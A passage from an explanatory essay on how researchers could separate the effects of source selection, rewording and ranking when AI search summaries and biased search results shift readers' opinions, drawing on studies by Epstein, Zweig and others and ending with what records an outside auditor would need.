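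These are also averages over groups. The same person can't both read the answer and not read it, so the method can't show how much of one reader's change of mind was due to the system.

### Which groups the experiments had

None of the experiments on AI summaries described so far had all four groups, and most had only one or two. The table includes two further studies. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people who searched for debated topics, such as school uniforms, tended to adopt the featured snippet's stance and borrowed its reasoning when they explained their views. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions using ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant, and did worse when the Overview was wrong.

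| Experiment | What it compared | What it can attribute | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews (Alessa and colleagues) | F with T | Selection and wording together, for summaries that had turned a review positive | How the two divide |
| Search summaries (Xu and colleagues) | F with F plus T | The effect of adding a slanted summary to its own sources | Whether selection, wording or repetition caused it |
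| History (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia with T | The effect of reading GPT-4o instead of Wikipedia | Any of the three parts, since GPT-4o had no source text |
| Health questions (*Can You Tell Me?*) | Links with an Overview | The harm from a wrong answer at the top of the page | Whether a wrong extract would do as much harm |
| Featured snippets (Bink and colleagues) | Extracts with different stances | The effect of one extract rather than another | Whether new wording would add anything |

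In the search experiment, both groups saw all 12 results behind the summaries, so the sources alone can't explain the difference. But the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from selection, because no group saw only the four favourable results, word for word. The researchers also chose the slant, so the selection was as much theirs as the model's.

Separating selection from wording takes a lot of people. Suppose the answers in the library example have a standard deviation of 25 points. The wording effect of 2 points is then a *d* of 0.08. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, researchers would need

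2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.08² = 2,450

people in each of groups E and T. The whole search experiment had 2,004.

### Changing opinions without writing anything

A ranked list of links has no wording effect, because the system writes nothing that people read. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of the links alone can change opinions. They reported that putting pages favourable to one candidate at the top could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

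Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the test on topics other than elections. In 2016 they recruited 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. For each topic they collected 30 real web pages and had five people rate which side each page favoured. Participants could use a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. One group saw the pages ordered from most to least favourable to one side, another saw the reverse order, and a third saw pages favouring each side in alternation.

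In this design, the participants' views before the search roughly correspond to N, the alternating order to F, and a biased order to E. They rated their position on AI from −5 (against) to +5 (in favour).

| Order of the pages | Before | After | Change | Source effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1.31 | 1.03 | −0.28 | −0.28 | – |
| Favourable first | 1.62 | 1.99 | +0.37 | −0.28 | +0.65 |
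| Unfavourable first | 1.78 | 0.18 | −1.60 | −0.28 | −1.32 |

People's opinions moved further when the pages were in a biased order than when the two sides alternated. Across the three topics, the two groups differed afterwards by a *d* of 0.18 to 0.47. The deliberately slanted AI texts in the last section had effects of 0.13 to 0.28. The comparison is rough, because Epstein and Li had screened out people with strong views, who are presumably harder to move. Still, a system can evidently change opinions about as much by arranging other people's words as by writing its own.

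The percentages that made this research famous are much less reliable. Zweig shows in *Watching the watchers* that they add together shifts towards opposing candidates, although a real search engine can't favour both at once. In one early experiment, the ranking that favoured candidate A raised A's support from 8 to 22 people in a group of 34, and the ranking that favoured B raised B's support from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the gains of 14 and 1 and divided the total by the 31 people who had already supported the favoured candidate, which gives 48%.

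In their most realistic experiment, with Indian voters just before an actual election, each ranking gained its candidate the support of only 2% to 4% of the people shown it. That experiment had no balanced ranking for comparison either, so some of the gain may have come simply from reading about the candidates. Zweig accepts that order has an effect, but a much smaller one than Epstein has claimed in public. Epstein and Li's headline figure of 25.0% for AI also makes the effect look larger, because it is the increase in the number of people who chose the favoured side, from 124 to 155. Those 31 extra people were only 13% of the 246 in the two groups.

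*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) tested a measure of how biased a ranking is, and found that it helped to predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles. This suggests that the articles changed people's opinions and the ranking affected which articles they read. Someone who reads only the top page reads nothing written by the search engine, but she would have read a different page if the engine had ranked another one first.

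### What the reader would have read instead

Comparing an answer with F is a good way to judge whether the answer conveys its sources. But hardly anyone would read eight web pages about a library, so F is a poor guide to what would happen if Google stopped showing Overviews.

The experiment that removed Overviews with a browser extension gives a better idea of what people would have read instead. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, looked at searches for which Google had an Overview to show. With the Overview, 72% ended without a click on an ordinary link to another site. Without it, 54% did, and people clicked on an average of 1.3 links in the other 46%. So without the Overview, people would have read only headlines and snippets in most of these searches and opened a page or two in the rest.

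A realistic comparison is therefore a mixture. To return to invented numbers, suppose people who saw only the snippets would average 51 and people who clicked would average 55. The mixture is

0.54 × 51 + 0.46 × 55 = 53

and the system's text, at 61, moved people by 8 points. This is the effect of having an Overview, but it isn't the whole of Google's influence, because Google also chose the snippets and ranked the links.

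### Selecting first or rewording first

In the library example, passages were selected first and reworded second. A researcher could instead have the system reword all eight pages without leaving anything out, then cut the reworded text down to the final answer. Suppose people who read the full reworded version average 55, compared with 54 for the original pages. Rewording then adds 1 point and cutting adds 6. The total is still 7, but in this order the wording effect is 1 point instead of 2.

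This happens whenever selection and wording affect each other, for example if confident wording is more persuasive when the objections are missing. Averaging over both orders gives 1.5 points for wording and 5.5 for selection, which avoids choosing an order arbitrarily but requires a fifth group of readers.

Such interactions can be large, as Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. They placed a box above search results about two Australian politicians. The box mixed quotations with new wording, such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." When the results were balanced, adding a box increased votes for the candidate it favoured by 38.6%, on the measure that Zweig criticises. When the results already favoured the same candidate, the increase was 48.7% with a box and 44.1% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly the same box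 could therefore account for a large shift or almost none, depending on the ranking below it.

### The reader's question and the AI label

Readers influence the answers they get by how they phrase their questions. "Benefits of raw milk" and "is raw milk dangerous" bring up different pages, and people presumably choose between such questions partly based on what they already believe. Someone who compared the views of people who asked different questions could therefore mistake their earlier opinions for the system's influence.

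One solution is to let people ask a question and then randomly assign the slant of the answer. Epstein, Lee and colleagues did this with an imitation of Amazon's Alexa. People picked questions from a list of ten, and each answer had two versions that were nearly identical except that the politicians' names were swapped. A single answer increased votes for the favoured politician by 43.8%, again on the disputed measure. But the two versions contradicted each other on what the politicians wanted, so the experiment tests the effect of false information more than that of slanted summaries.

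Random answers don't completely separate the user's share of a changed belief from the system's in a longer conversation, because the first answer may prompt the second question. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) began to study this by simulating sessions of three searches and varying the rank and number of opinionated results.

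People may also react to knowing that an AI wrote the text. The passages in E come from newspapers and other websites, while T comes from a machine, so the wording effect includes any effect of the label. Researchers could isolate the label's effect by telling another group that a journalist wrote the same text. In the experiments described earlier, labels made no difference to persuasion, and Karell and colleagues found the same for factual recall.

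A more detailed warning can further reduce the effect of a biased ranking. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested rankings of 30 pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, on 3,600 people in 39 countries. A biased order increased votes for the favoured man by 39.0%. A banner naming the favoured man reduced this to 22.1%, and adding marks beside each link reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating between links that favoured Cameron and links that favoured Miliband eliminated the effect.

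### One slant and many readers

A wording effect of 2 points hardly matters for one reader, but it can matter when millions of people read text from the same system. As with the care records, the slants of many editors partly cancel out, while one system's doesn't. If 100 editors work independently and each has a slant of typically about 2 points in a random direction, their average slant is typically about

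2 / √100 = 0.2 points

If one system writes all the summaries, its slant stays at 2 points.

Epstein and Li make a similar argument about search. They say that advertisements and newspaper editorials compete, whereas one search engine handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China, so nobody can counter its bias. AI summaries come from more companies, but the companies' biases may not cancel out. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* covers three competing browsers, whose summaries had less political bias overall than the articles they summarized. Any influence this has on readers could well go in the same direction for all three.

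Repetition may also increase the effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that opinions shift further as people see more content with the same bias.

Experiments on separate individuals miss part of this influence. If most of a reader's neighbours have seen the summary, she may hear its points from them without reading it herself. In real life, then, the system would have some effect even on people in group N. To measure that effect, researchers would have to show the summary to everyone in some towns and nobody in others.

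### What an auditor would need

To work out these effects for a real product, an outside auditor has to know how the system responded to actual searches. Epstein and Li point out that search engines generate their output on the spot, and that it disappears without a record once the user has seen it. The auditor would need at least the following.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The question, its date and any earlier questions in the session | Separating the user's share from the system's |
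| The pages retrieved, as they stood that day | Recreating F |
| The passages in the model's input, in order | Recreating E |
| The output as the user saw it, with its links, label and position | Recreating T |
| The model version, instructions and settings | Running the system again without a particular passage |

With these records, the auditor could show F, E and T to volunteers long after the original search. The auditor needs copies of the pages because websites change. A list of citations can't replace the passages, because the pages an answer cites aren't always the ones that shaped it.

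Outsiders can collect some of this. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded whether an Overview appeared, where it was on the page, which links surrounded it, and what people clicked. It covered 70,132 searches in two weeks by the 770 people in the two main groups. An extension could also save the text of each Overview. But it can't capture the pages that Google retrieved and didn't cite, or the passages that went into the model, so Google would have to supply those.

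Regulators have begun to ask for data, but not yet for data that would show what an AI system selected or how it changed the wording. According to PPC Land, a British competition rule requires Google to report clicks from each of its AI features, but Google's reports for publishers count only how often their pages appear. Click figures would help to establish what people read besides the summary.

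Full records would create a privacy problem, since people ask search engines about their illnesses and debts. Auditors need only averages, so a random sample without names would be enough, although a detailed question can still identify the person who asked it. Auditors could avoid this by submitting their own questions, but then they would learn less about the answers ordinary users get.
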